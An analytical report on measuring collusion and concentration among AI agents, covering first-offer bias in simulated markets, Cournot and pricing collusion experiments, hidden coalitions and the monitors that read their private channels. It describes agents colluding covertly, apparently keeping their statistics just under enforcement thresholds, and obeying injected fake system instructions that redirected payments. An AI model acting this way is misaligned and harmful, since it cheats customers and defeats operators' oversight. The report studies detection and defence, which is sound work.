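The median response times look excellent only because they exclude posts that nobody answered. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 40.4% of posts received a comment and 52.3% of those got the first one within a minute, so only 21% of all posts got a comment within a minute. It is normal for an agent on Moltbook to get no answer to most of its posts, but the same reply rate would mean something had broken in a system where agents assign each other work.

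The average pair of agents in Zhang and colleagues' data had only 2.3 interactions, so two agents that reply to each other dozens of times would stand out. But an operator with several accounts doesn't need to make them talk to each other. To look for accounts like the four heavy commenters, an analyst can draw a different graph that links two accounts whenever they comment on the same post within a minute. The pairs to look for are those linked far more often than other pairs of equally busy and equally fast accounts.

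## Buying agents that take the first offer: Magentic Marketplace

A fast reply on Moltbook was mainly a clue to who or what was writing, but in a market it can also win the sale. If customers' agents accept the first offer they receive, the quickest seller gets most of the business, and the interaction records look as concentrated as those of colluders. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) observed customers' agents accepting first offers in a simulated market they built at Microsoft.

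### How the market works

Every customer and business in the market has its own agent. A customer's agent might receive a request for a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, messages some of the businesses it finds, receives order proposals and pays for the one it accepts. Businesses can't search for customers, so they wait for an agent to contact them. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, and each run had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. One version of the market had Mexican restaurants and the other had home-improvement contractors.

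Bansal and colleagues measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

$$U = V F - P$$

Here *P* is the price paid and *V* is the value of the order to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. For example, if the items cost $10 on average, a suitable order at $9 leaves the customer $11 better off. The same order from a restaurant without the required live music leaves the customer $9 worse off, even though the payment went through and the order would count as a success in a simple log. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

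The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the directory returned only the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the proprietary models still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

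### Checking the 10-to-30-fold advantage

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's summary of the study, gives the share of purchases that went to the first, second and third proposals an agent received:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
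| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Another open model, Qwen3-14b, completed no purchases in this test. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first proposal, choosing it 60% of the time in the contractor market and the third proposal 13.3% of the time.

In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues report "10-30x advantages for response speed over quality". The multiple is the selection rate for first proposals divided by the rate for third proposals. For GPT-4.1 it is 60 ÷ 13.3, or 4.5, which is below that range. The ratios in the table are 14, 13 and 12, and two models have no ratio because they never chose a third proposal. Pooling the five models gives selection rates of 92%, 4% and 4% for first, second and third proposals, and a ratio of 23.

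The exact ratio is unreliable because the samples were probably tiny. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only 15 purchases. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen the third proposal twice instead of once, its ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. The preference for the first proposal is much harder to doubt, because an agent choosing at random among three proposals would pick the first at least 14 times out of 15 in about two of every million such tests.

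The evidence does not fully support the words "over quality". The ratio compares early offers with late ones, and the researchers report no difference in quality between them. If three offers are equally good, the customer saves time and loses nothing by taking the first. To show that agents put speed ahead of quality, a researcher would have to make the late offer better by a known amount. Bansal and colleagues infer that agents would usually still choose the early offer, which is plausible because some never waited for a second one.

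The order of the search results mattered much less than which business replied first. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often.

### Worse purchases from longer lists

Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Customers did worse with longer lists, whichever model their agents used. In the restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Microsoft's summary gives a smaller decline for GPT-5, about 30%.

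Most agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' welfare fell by about a fifth. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, some of which then made the first offer. Suppose an agent contacts 20 businesses, five of which meet the customer's needs, and all 20 are equally likely to reply first. If the agent accepts the first offer without checking it, it makes a bad purchase three times out of four. Long conversations may also have confused the models, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

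Because buying agents tend to take the first offer, an operator should measure partner concentration by payments, which show whom an agent depends on, rather than by messages. An agent that sends one message to each of 100 businesses has a Herfindahl index of 0.01 for messages, but if it then buys from the same quick seller every day, its index for payments is 1.

### How speed concentrates business without collusion

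Suppose three equally good sellers receive every request, and customers' agents accept the first, second and third offers at the pooled rates of 92%, 4% and 4%. The sellers' market shares then depend on how regularly the same one replies first:

| Who replies first | Fastest seller's share | Share of each other seller | Herfindahl index | Effective number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller equally often | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
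| One seller 60% of the time, the others 20% each | 56.8% | 21.6% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| The same seller every time | 92% | 4% | 0.85 | 1.2 |

In the second row, for example, the fastest seller gets 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 4% = 56.8% of the business. The resulting index is almost the same as agent A's 0.415 in the first section, so a habit of taking the first offer could also explain A's record.

The customers' agents in this example don't coordinate, but they all end up with the same partner because they share the habit of taking the first offer. The sellers have no agreement either, unlike firms that divide a market between them, and don't need to know about each other.

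The size of the lead doesn't matter. A seller that is always 50 milliseconds faster than its rivals gets the same 92% as one that is always an hour faster. An operator comparing median response times of 2.00 and 2.05 seconds could easily dismiss speed as an explanation. Counting how often each seller's offer arrives first would be more informative.

The operator can then compare how often each seller wins when it replies first and when it doesn't. If speed explains everything, every seller in the example will win about 92% of the sales when it replies first and 4% when it doesn't. A seller that still wins 70% when it replies late must have some other advantage. But this comparison can be misleading with ordinary logs, because an agent may contact its favourite seller first. That seller's offer then tends to arrive first because the agent already prefers that seller.

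### Favourite tools and favourite places on the page

Agents also favour some options over others when response time plays no part. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a choice between online tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They used ten groups of five tools, with 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool appeared at the top once.

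They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $p_i$ is the share of choices going to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. If one of five tools gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.4, and the Herfindahl index is also 0.4. The researchers calculated δ for the tools themselves and again for positions in the list. Average bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 across the models, and average bias towards particular positions ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the least bias towards tools and the most towards positions.

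An operator who looks only at each tool's share of requests can miss a position bias. If five tools rotate through the list, an agent that always picks the top one gives each tool exactly 20% of its requests and looks impartial. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) gives the same warning for choices between two products. If each product appears first half the time, an agent that always picks the first one seems to have no preference.

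Blankenstein and colleagues measured seven features that might explain the bias towards particular tools, but together these accounted for less than 40% of the variation in a linear model. Models tended to choose tools whose descriptions resembled the request, and scrambling the descriptions changed their choices more reliably than scrambling the names. When the researchers trained a small model further on text full of details about one tool, that tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. An agent can therefore develop a preference during training, before it has dealt with any partner.

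Five of the seven models, each from a different developer, mostly favoured the same tools, so switching to another developer's model might not spread the business more widely.

Shopping agents behave similarly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in two rows of four, shuffling their positions and varying their prices, ratings and labels. They estimate that a product Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

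Some products never sold in these tests, including two brands of stapler. Other results depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top, and the products it chose most often changed. An operator could mistake such a shift for sudden agreement among customers. In a later version of the study, Allouah and colleagues again describe demand that is concentrated but unstable.

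All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Microsoft's market with 2026 models. Buecheler and colleagues still found a bias towards the first option in a study published in October 2026, but their main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models may do better, since Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger ones. But the updated Gemini was also biased, in a different direction from the earlier version, so operators shouldn't count on an improvement and need to test the version they use.

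### When a partner deserves its share

Concentration is deserved when the favoured partner does better work or charges less. Speed can also be a good reason if the customer needs a quick answer. Allouah and colleagues found that agents respond to quality. When an agent chose a product 10% of the time, raising the product's average rating by 0.1 stars increased its share to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model.

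Forcing agents to spread their business can therefore lower their success rates. Blankenstein and colleagues propose using a small model to find all the tools that can do a job and choosing one at random. In their tests, the model almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice works well when the options are equally good, but agent A's main partner succeeded 98.3% of the time and the other four averaged 77.5%. If each of those four performs at that average, choosing equally among all five would cut A's success rate from 90% to about 82%.

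To find out why an agent favours a partner, an operator can give the agent several offers with the same price and content, and randomise their order, delays and seller names independently of one another. If the fastest offer always carried the same name, the operator could not tell whether the agent preferred the name or the speed.

| What the choices follow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The offer that arrives first | First-offer bias |
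| The top of the list, when all offers arrive together | Position bias |
| One name, wherever and whenever it appears | A preference from training or earlier dealings |
| None of these | The agent's usual favourite probably wins on price or content |

If an agent chose at random among five sellers in 100 trials, each name would usually get between 12% and 28% of the choices. If one name got 60%, the agent clearly had a preference that the offers could not justify.

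A preference for a name can still be sensible, because the name may be the agent's only way to recognize a partner with a good record. The operator can check this by attaching each partner's past success rate to its offers and shuffling the names again. If the agent now follows the success rates, it was using the names as a guide to quality, but if it still follows one name, it is ignoring better information.

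The operator also needs to know how strong the bias is, and a selection rate near 100% can't show that. To measure the strength of sales phrases such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", Buecheler and colleagues attached them to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For each of six phrases or combinations of phrases, the agent chose the product with the phrasing at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

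The same method could measure how much extra agents will pay for a faster offer. An operator could gradually raise the price of the fastest offer while leaving a slower, otherwise identical offer unchanged. The agents' bias does little damage if they switch when the fast offer costs 1% more, but if most of them still accept it at 20% more, they are overpaying to save a few seconds.

The shuffling test can't prove whether a partner does good or bad work. An agent that always takes the first offer may happen to deal with the best seller. Concentrating its purchases on that seller is then justified for the moment, but the agent will probably stay even if the quality drops, as long as the replies remain fast. The operator can test for this by giving the agent a fast offer that is worse than a slow one and seeing which it takes.

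### When everyone depends on the same seller

Relying on one seller makes failures affect many customers at once, though it doesn't necessarily make them more common. If 100 customers use three sellers, each out of service one day in a hundred, then on average one customer a day loses service, however the customers are divided. An outage affects about 33 customers when the sellers have equal shares, but 92 when it hits a seller with 92% of the business, and the two small sellers probably can't take them all.

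The Herfindahl index measures this risk. If all sellers are equally likely to fail and one customer's seller does, the index gives the share of all customers expected to lose their seller at the same time. In the earlier example, that share is 33% when each seller replies first equally often and 85% when the same seller always replies first.

A favoured seller can also raise its prices. Using a statistical model, Allouah and colleagues estimate that moving from the bottom row to the top would let a seller roughly double its price without selling less to buying agents running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimated increase was only 17%. A first offer may influence other prices too. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a simulated market shifted the other side's opening offers towards it, even though those agents were free to start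 elsewhere.

Customers whose agents use the same model also share its weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions containing false claims, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained text disguised as system instructions to choose that business. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, these disguised instructions redirected all payments to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Spreading customers across several sellers would give little protection against such an attack, because one piece of text could redirect all their agents to the same seller.

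A market operator can remove the reward for speed by holding all offers for a few seconds and then showing them in random order. In the example with three sellers, this would reduce the index from 0.85 to 0.33. An agent that takes the first offer it sees would then get a random offer instead of the fastest one, so it would be no better at choosing.

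## Simulated collusion measured against a known benchmark

Magentic Marketplace measured how far its agents fell short of the best possible result, which could be calculated because the value of every order to every customer was known. The designer of a simulated market can study collusion in the same way, by setting the costs and demand, working out what independent sellers would do, and measuring how far the agents depart from it.

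### Two firms and two goods

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models run two competing firms. In every round, each firm decides how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can't send each other messages, but they see past prices, outputs and profits.

The price of a good is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total output of both firms. One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If its rival makes *r* units of a good, a firm with unit cost *c* earns the most by making

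$$q=100-c-\frac{r}{2}$$

For each good, both firms are following this rule when the low-cost firm makes 46.7 units and the high-cost firm makes 26.7. This is the Cournot–Nash outcome, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

The Herfindahl index for each good is then 0.537, slightly above the 0.5 of an equal split, because the cheaper producer sells more. The study measures specialisation with the coefficient of variation of a firm's outputs of the two goods. In the Cournot–Nash outcome it is 0.27. Both statistics become excesses over the benchmark:

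$$\text{excess}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{Nash}}{\text{Nash}}$$

Firms that divide the market each take one good and leave the other to their rival, so both excesses rise. But very different behaviour can produce the same excesses:

| | Output of low-cost and high-cost firm | Price | Profit per firm | Excess Herfindahl index | Excess specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot–Nash | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 | 0 |
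| Perfect market division | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 0.86 | 2.67 |
| Low-cost firm floods the market | 100 and 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 2.67 |
| Frequent result in an earlier experiment | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 0.66 | 2.24 |

Customers pay the most in the second row and the least in the third, but the excesses are identical. The last row is a split that language models often reached in the 2024 experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate. Those firms had largely divided the market, but they produced so much that customers paid less, and the firms earned slightly less, than in the Cournot–Nash outcome. Excess concentration therefore shows that firms have divided a market, but an operator also needs the price to know whether anyone is worse off.

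### What a ban and a fine changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sorted runs into five tiers. Tier 0 means no excess on either measure, and tier 1 means any excess at all. A run reaches tier 4, "severe" collusion, if excess specialisation is above 1.5 or the excess Herfindahl index is above 0.8. The thresholds are lower when both measures are high.

The simulations used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. There were 90 runs without governance, 90 with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with enforcement by a program that could warn, fine or suspend a firm.

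| | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Mean excess Herfindahl index | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean excess specialisation (more specialised firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini firms had a higher mean tier with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered the mean tier for all six pairings. A fine deters collusion if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Perfect market division earns each firm an extra 356 per round, and the lowest fine is 35% of a round's profit, or 630. That fine alone would deter a firm that expected to pay it in at least 56% of rounds.

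However, the program fined firms partly for high concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that determined the tiers. To earn relief from a fine, firms had to bring the Herfindahl index to 0.65 or lower. The average excess of 0.18 corresponds to an index of about 0.63, just below that limit. The firms may have either stopped colluding or learned to keep their statistics below the limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage such gaming.

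It is also unclear whether the ungoverned firms earned more than the Cournot–Nash benchmark, because that depends on how many rounds each run lasted. The benchmark profit is 2,889 per round for the two firms together, so the 79,829 they earned over a whole run equals 27.6 rounds at the benchmark. If each run lasted 25 rounds, they earned 11% more than the benchmark. If each lasted 50, as in the 2024 experiment, they earned 45% less. The study's "profit excess" of 26.6 doesn't settle this, because it matches the profit of a whole run divided by the benchmark for a single round, minus one.

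No run under any regime was in tier 0. Small random errors are enough to put firms in tier 1, so being in that tier is weak evidence of collusion. The study also had no firms known to be honest, so the enforcement program's false-positive rate is unknown.

### Regret in a cooperative team

Agents on the same team are supposed to pursue a common goal, so the benchmark is the best result they could achieve together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark to look for hidden coalitions in teams that allocate software tasks, schedule meetings or run hospitals. Each task's score is a sum of separate parts, so the researchers can calculate how the score would have changed if one agent had chosen differently, without running the team again.

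Overall regret is the best possible team score minus the team's actual score. Each agent also has its own regret, the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition members' average regret.

Suppose agents A, B and C are choosing jobs, and A and B have a private agreement. A takes the job that C does best, and A and B persuade C to take a job worth 4 points although one worth 7 is still free.

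| | Best joint result | Points obtained | Most the agent could get by switching | Own regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Team | 26 | 22 | | |

The overall regret is 4 points and the coalition advantage is 3. If A and B had obtained 11 points each and could not have done better, the team would still have scored 26 and the overall regret would have been zero, although C was just as badly off. The same pattern appeared in the hospital simulation, where coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies and were told to stay covert usually gained an advantage over the other agents, while overall regret stayed about the same as in an honest team.

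Honest agents also make mistakes, so positive regret alone doesn't reveal collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compared each team with a control group that had the same prompts and tasks but no private channel.

### Collusion on paper

In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel, with no suggestion that they should collude. Another group also received an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward. A language model rated the conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion central to the discussion). The researchers tested 19 models:

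| Compared with no private channel | Private channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these counts that unprompted collusion tends to be hidden, with agents favouring each other without talking about it. The count of 11 is weak support for this, because at least 11 of 19 models would move up about a third of the time if the private channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to move up or down.

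The paper's own statistical test gives good evidence that the private channel increased collusive talk, but poor evidence that it increased collusive action. Across all 19 models, the channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero.

Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose ordinary actions. Sometimes the agents are bad at colluding. In one test, colluders running on Kimi-K2-Instruct gained no significant advantage even when they chose first, because they passed over better options that were still available. In another, some coalitions did worse because both members went for the same task.

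The reverse pattern may exist in particular models. In 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1-mini, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 but the collusion rating by only 0.13 points. However, the researchers chose this model because its advantage was high in the first experiment, which makes a chance result more likely. The interval for the increase in advantage also started at only 0.07.

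Models whose collusion rating rose more did not gain more advantage, so an operator needs to check both measures. Suspending agents for what they say would remove some that never acted on it, and watching only results would miss a coalition that planned badly but may do better later.

Reading the private channel can also prevent most of the damage. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 Mini agents told to collude, a separate monitor running on the same model read their private messages and posted a warning on the public channel when they coordinated their choices. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

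### How the number of sellers changes the benchmark

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues had sellers set prices instead of quantities. The agents ran on an open DeepSeek model and had no access to the demand formula. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits, while "myopic" agents considered only the current round. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

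Two patient sellers settled at an average of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and close to the $1.92 that would maximise their joint profit. With three sellers the price rose to $2.00, and with four and five it fell. Keppo and colleagues compare all these prices with $1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower when there are more sellers, and solving the study's demand formula for each number gives a different picture:

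| Patient sellers | Observed price | Reported rise over $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Rise over that price | Price that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | $1.92 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | $2.05 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | $2.10 |

The three sellers charged exactly what a cartel would. With four sellers, the price was still as far above the competitive level as with two. Five sellers never settled on a common price, and their figure is the average of the lowest price in the last round. Even that is 15% above the benchmark rather than 3%. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion, but less than the original comparison suggests.

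### Mixing different agents

Keppo and colleagues also paired sellers that differed from each other:

| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One with a larger model, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
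| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Both myopic | About 0% |

Q-learning is a much simpler method that learns by trial and error which price pays best in each situation. Neither mixed pair with a Q-learning program settled on a stable price. The pair with models of different sizes settled on one, but took 458 rounds on average instead of 195. The larger model tended to lead, and the smaller one learned to follow.

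Keppo and colleagues argue that differences in patience disrupt collusion. But the mixed pair's 10% is almost exactly halfway between the 22% for two patient sellers and the 0% for two myopic ones, as we would expect if the myopic seller only lowered the pair's overall patience. The test of data access leaves a similar alternative open, because it included no pair in which both sellers lacked the other's prices. The lower price in that test could result from less information rather than from a difference between the sellers.

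In the Cournot experiment too, pairs of models from different companies divided the market about as much as matched pairs did. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that agents are independent just because they run on different models.

A rerun with GPT-5 Mini, using five runs per condition, shows how far agents can miss the benchmark for reasons other than collusion. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above even the most profitable cartel price. Two myopic sellers charged $1.05, 29% below the competitive price and only slightly above the cost of $1. The myopic pair clearly weren't colluding, but their error was larger than the 22% rise that counts as collusion for the DeepSeek pair. A departure from the benchmark can be a mistake, so an analyst also needs to know how accurately the same model prices when collusion is impossible. Keppo and colleagues tested this by giving DeepSeek a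 market to itself, and it came within 1% of the best price.

Telling two patient GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price to $1.04. But the written ban in the Cournot experiment had almost no effect on the tiers, so a result about prompts in one market may not hold in another.

### Replacing a colluding partner

An obvious response to collusion between two agents is to replace one of them. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion*, using the game by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In that game, agents check each other's work but can never send the complete log, so the correct number of approvals is zero.

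Cahyono saved the histories of 15 colluding pairs for each of three models and continued each history under different conditions. In one condition, a new agent with no memory replaced one of the two agents.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody replaced, reward continues** | | | |
| Rounds in which both agents approve | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| **One agent replaced, reward stops** | | | |
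| Rounds in which both agents approve | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Approvals by the remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Approvals by the newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **One agent replaced, reward continues** | | | |
| Runs in which collusion re-forms within five rounds | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| **Both agents replaced, reward continues** | | | |
| Runs in which collusion re-forms within five rounds | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

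When the reward stopped, mutual approvals fell to zero, but the remaining agent still approved most of the work it couldn't verify. An operator who counted only mutual approvals would think the replacement had worked. If the operator then paired that agent with a new partner that had the same habit, mutual approvals could return at once. Operators therefore need to calculate the approval rate for each agent as well as for each pair, and keep each agent's record when it changes partners.

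While the reward continued, collusion still re-formed in 69 of 90 runs after a model from another company replaced one of the agents. Without a replacement, collusion continued even after the agents learned that rewards had ended. Both agents approved in 56% of those rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini.

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every case. Deleting only one part of the memories, such as past messages or private notes, usually didn't end it. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty work, colluders with intact memories accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had learned to accept summaries but could still judge a full log properly.

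"Collusion" is a debatable word for this behaviour. Cahyono describes the first approvals as a reasonable adaptation to a rule nobody could follow, and treats their persistence as the problem. The rates may also be higher than they would be for colluding agents in general, because the study continued only with pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds.

### When the signal is in ordinary talk

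Agents can also coordinate through hidden signals in messages that look normal. The record of such a message shows the usual sender, recipient and time, and the exchange may end successfully, so success rates, partner concentration and response times need not change. Comparing outcomes with a benchmark can still reveal the effect, as it did in the Cournot market, where the firms exchanged no messages. But this works only if the collusion changes the measured outcome, and some forms leave every agent's own figures unchanged.

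An operator who reads the messages faces a different problem, because honest coordination can resemble collusion. An honest agent might have written one of the private messages that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion. In it, an agent chooses a task that suits it, suggests what its partner should do, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

Nakamura and colleagues' rating scale gives 3 points out of 5 for "clear coordination consistent with collusion", and the model that monitored private channels had instructions to flag agreements about tasks even if the messages mentioned no effect on others. Two agents with an extra channel will use it to plan, which could account for some of the 0.51-point rise in the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

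Three people also read and rated 36 conversations, for comparison with the automated ratings. The model's ranking agreed fairly well with the human consensus on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was lower, at 0.37, for attempts to tamper with other agents' decisions.

An operator who runs the models can also examine their activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing text. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from runs labelled as honest or collusive. In principle, it could detect a plan that no reader would find in the messages. But if agents plan together in all the collusive examples and in none of the honest ones, the probe may learn to recognise planning rather than collusion. A fair test would include honest teams that coordinate as closely and privately as the colluders. Customers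 and market operators usually can't use a probe because they lack access to the activations of other companies' models.

### Why real markets rarely have a benchmark

In the Cournot simulation, the researchers knew each firm's costs. An operator of a real market would have to estimate them, and a small error can make honest firms appear to be colluding. Suppose the firms' true unit costs are 40 and 50, but the operator believes they are 42.5 and 47.5. The operator would expect a specialisation of 0.14, while honest firms would show 0.27. That is an excess of 1.0, which the study's scale classes as tier 3, "strong" collusion. If the operator believed that both firms had the same costs, the expected specialisation would be zero and the operator could not calculate the excess.

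Regret has similar requirements. Nakamura and colleagues' method needs an explicit team goal, a score that can be divided into each agent's contribution, and a list of who belongs to the coalition. In a real system, the operator is usually trying to find out who belongs to it. Most work also continues over many steps, so a choice that looks selfish at first may help the team later.

An operator without a calculated benchmark could compare established agents with fresh copies that have no shared history. This comparison worked in Cahyono's approval game because the fresh agents followed the rule. It failed in pilot tests of a pricing market and an auction, where the fresh agents did not start out competing. The two groups could therefore behave alike, and neither would show how competitive agents behave.

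## Two human cases with a known answer: Swiss road building and conference reviewing

An operator without a benchmark may flag a group of agents and never learn whether the flag was right. Two studies tested similar statistics on people in cases where the answer is known. In one, economists used bidding records to flag a group of Swiss road builders, and the competition authority then searched the firms' offices and uncovered a cartel. In the other, computer scientists planted rings of dishonest reviewers in the records of scientific conferences and found that existing algorithms missed many of the rings.

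### How a cartel changes the bids

A public buyer that wants a road repaired asks several firms for bids and usually accepts the lowest. Firms in a bid-rigging cartel agree beforehand which of them will win, and the others submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win. *Screening for bid rigging in road construction* (Karagök and Müller, 2024) reports that a cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino raised prices by 35% on average.

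Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, describe a screen that grew out of a project at the Swiss Competition Commission (WEKO). It uses only the bids that buyers already record, because asking firms for data would warn a cartel to destroy the evidence. The screen starts with two measures of each tender. One is the coefficient of variation of the bids, the same statistic that Li applied to posting times. The other is the relative distance:

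$$RD=\frac{b_2-b_1}{s_L}$$

where $b_1$ is the lowest bid, $b_2$ is the second lowest and $s_L$ is the standard deviation of the losing bids. In a rigged tender, the gap at the bottom tends to be large. Buyers also consider quality, so cartels usually put the chosen winner 3% to 5% below the next bid to be safe. The losing bids tend to be close together because no firm wants to look overpriced.

Three invented tenders show how the measures behave:

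| | Bids (thousand francs) | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cartel | 500, 520, 524, 528, 532 | 0.024 | 3.9 |
| Independent firms | 500, 512, 545, 580, 610 | 0.084 | 0.3 |
| Careful cartel | 500, 520, 545, 580, 610 | 0.081 | 0.5 |

The careful cartel has the same winner and price as the typical one, but it spreads out its cover bids, so it looks like a group of independent firms. The drawback is that the firms that bid 580 and 610 look expensive to a buyer they hope to work for later.

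Imhof and colleagues took their threshold for the coefficient of variation from cartels that WEKO had already exposed. In Ticino, where nearly every local firm took part, the average coefficient was 0.03 during the cartel and 0.098 after it collapsed. In a looser cartel in the canton of Aargau, it was 0.06. The researchers therefore flagged a tender if its coefficient of variation was at most 0.06 and its relative distance was above 1.

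Many honest tenders have a relative distance above 1. If every bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between two prices, this happens in 59% of tenders with three bids, 43% with four and about a third with five. Also requiring a low coefficient of variation removes many of these, but honest firms with similar costs, or automated bidders running the same software, can submit similar bids too. Some cartels don't reduce the variation. Imhof and colleagues cite a study that found unusually steady prices in a cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, but couldn't confirm the pattern in a citric acid cartel.

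### From 138 firms to six

Imhof and colleagues had 1,491 bids from 138 firms for 282 road contracts that one canton awarded between 2004 and 2010. Neither measure changed noticeably over time, so there was no sign of a cartel covering the whole market. They then looked for one involving only some of the firms.

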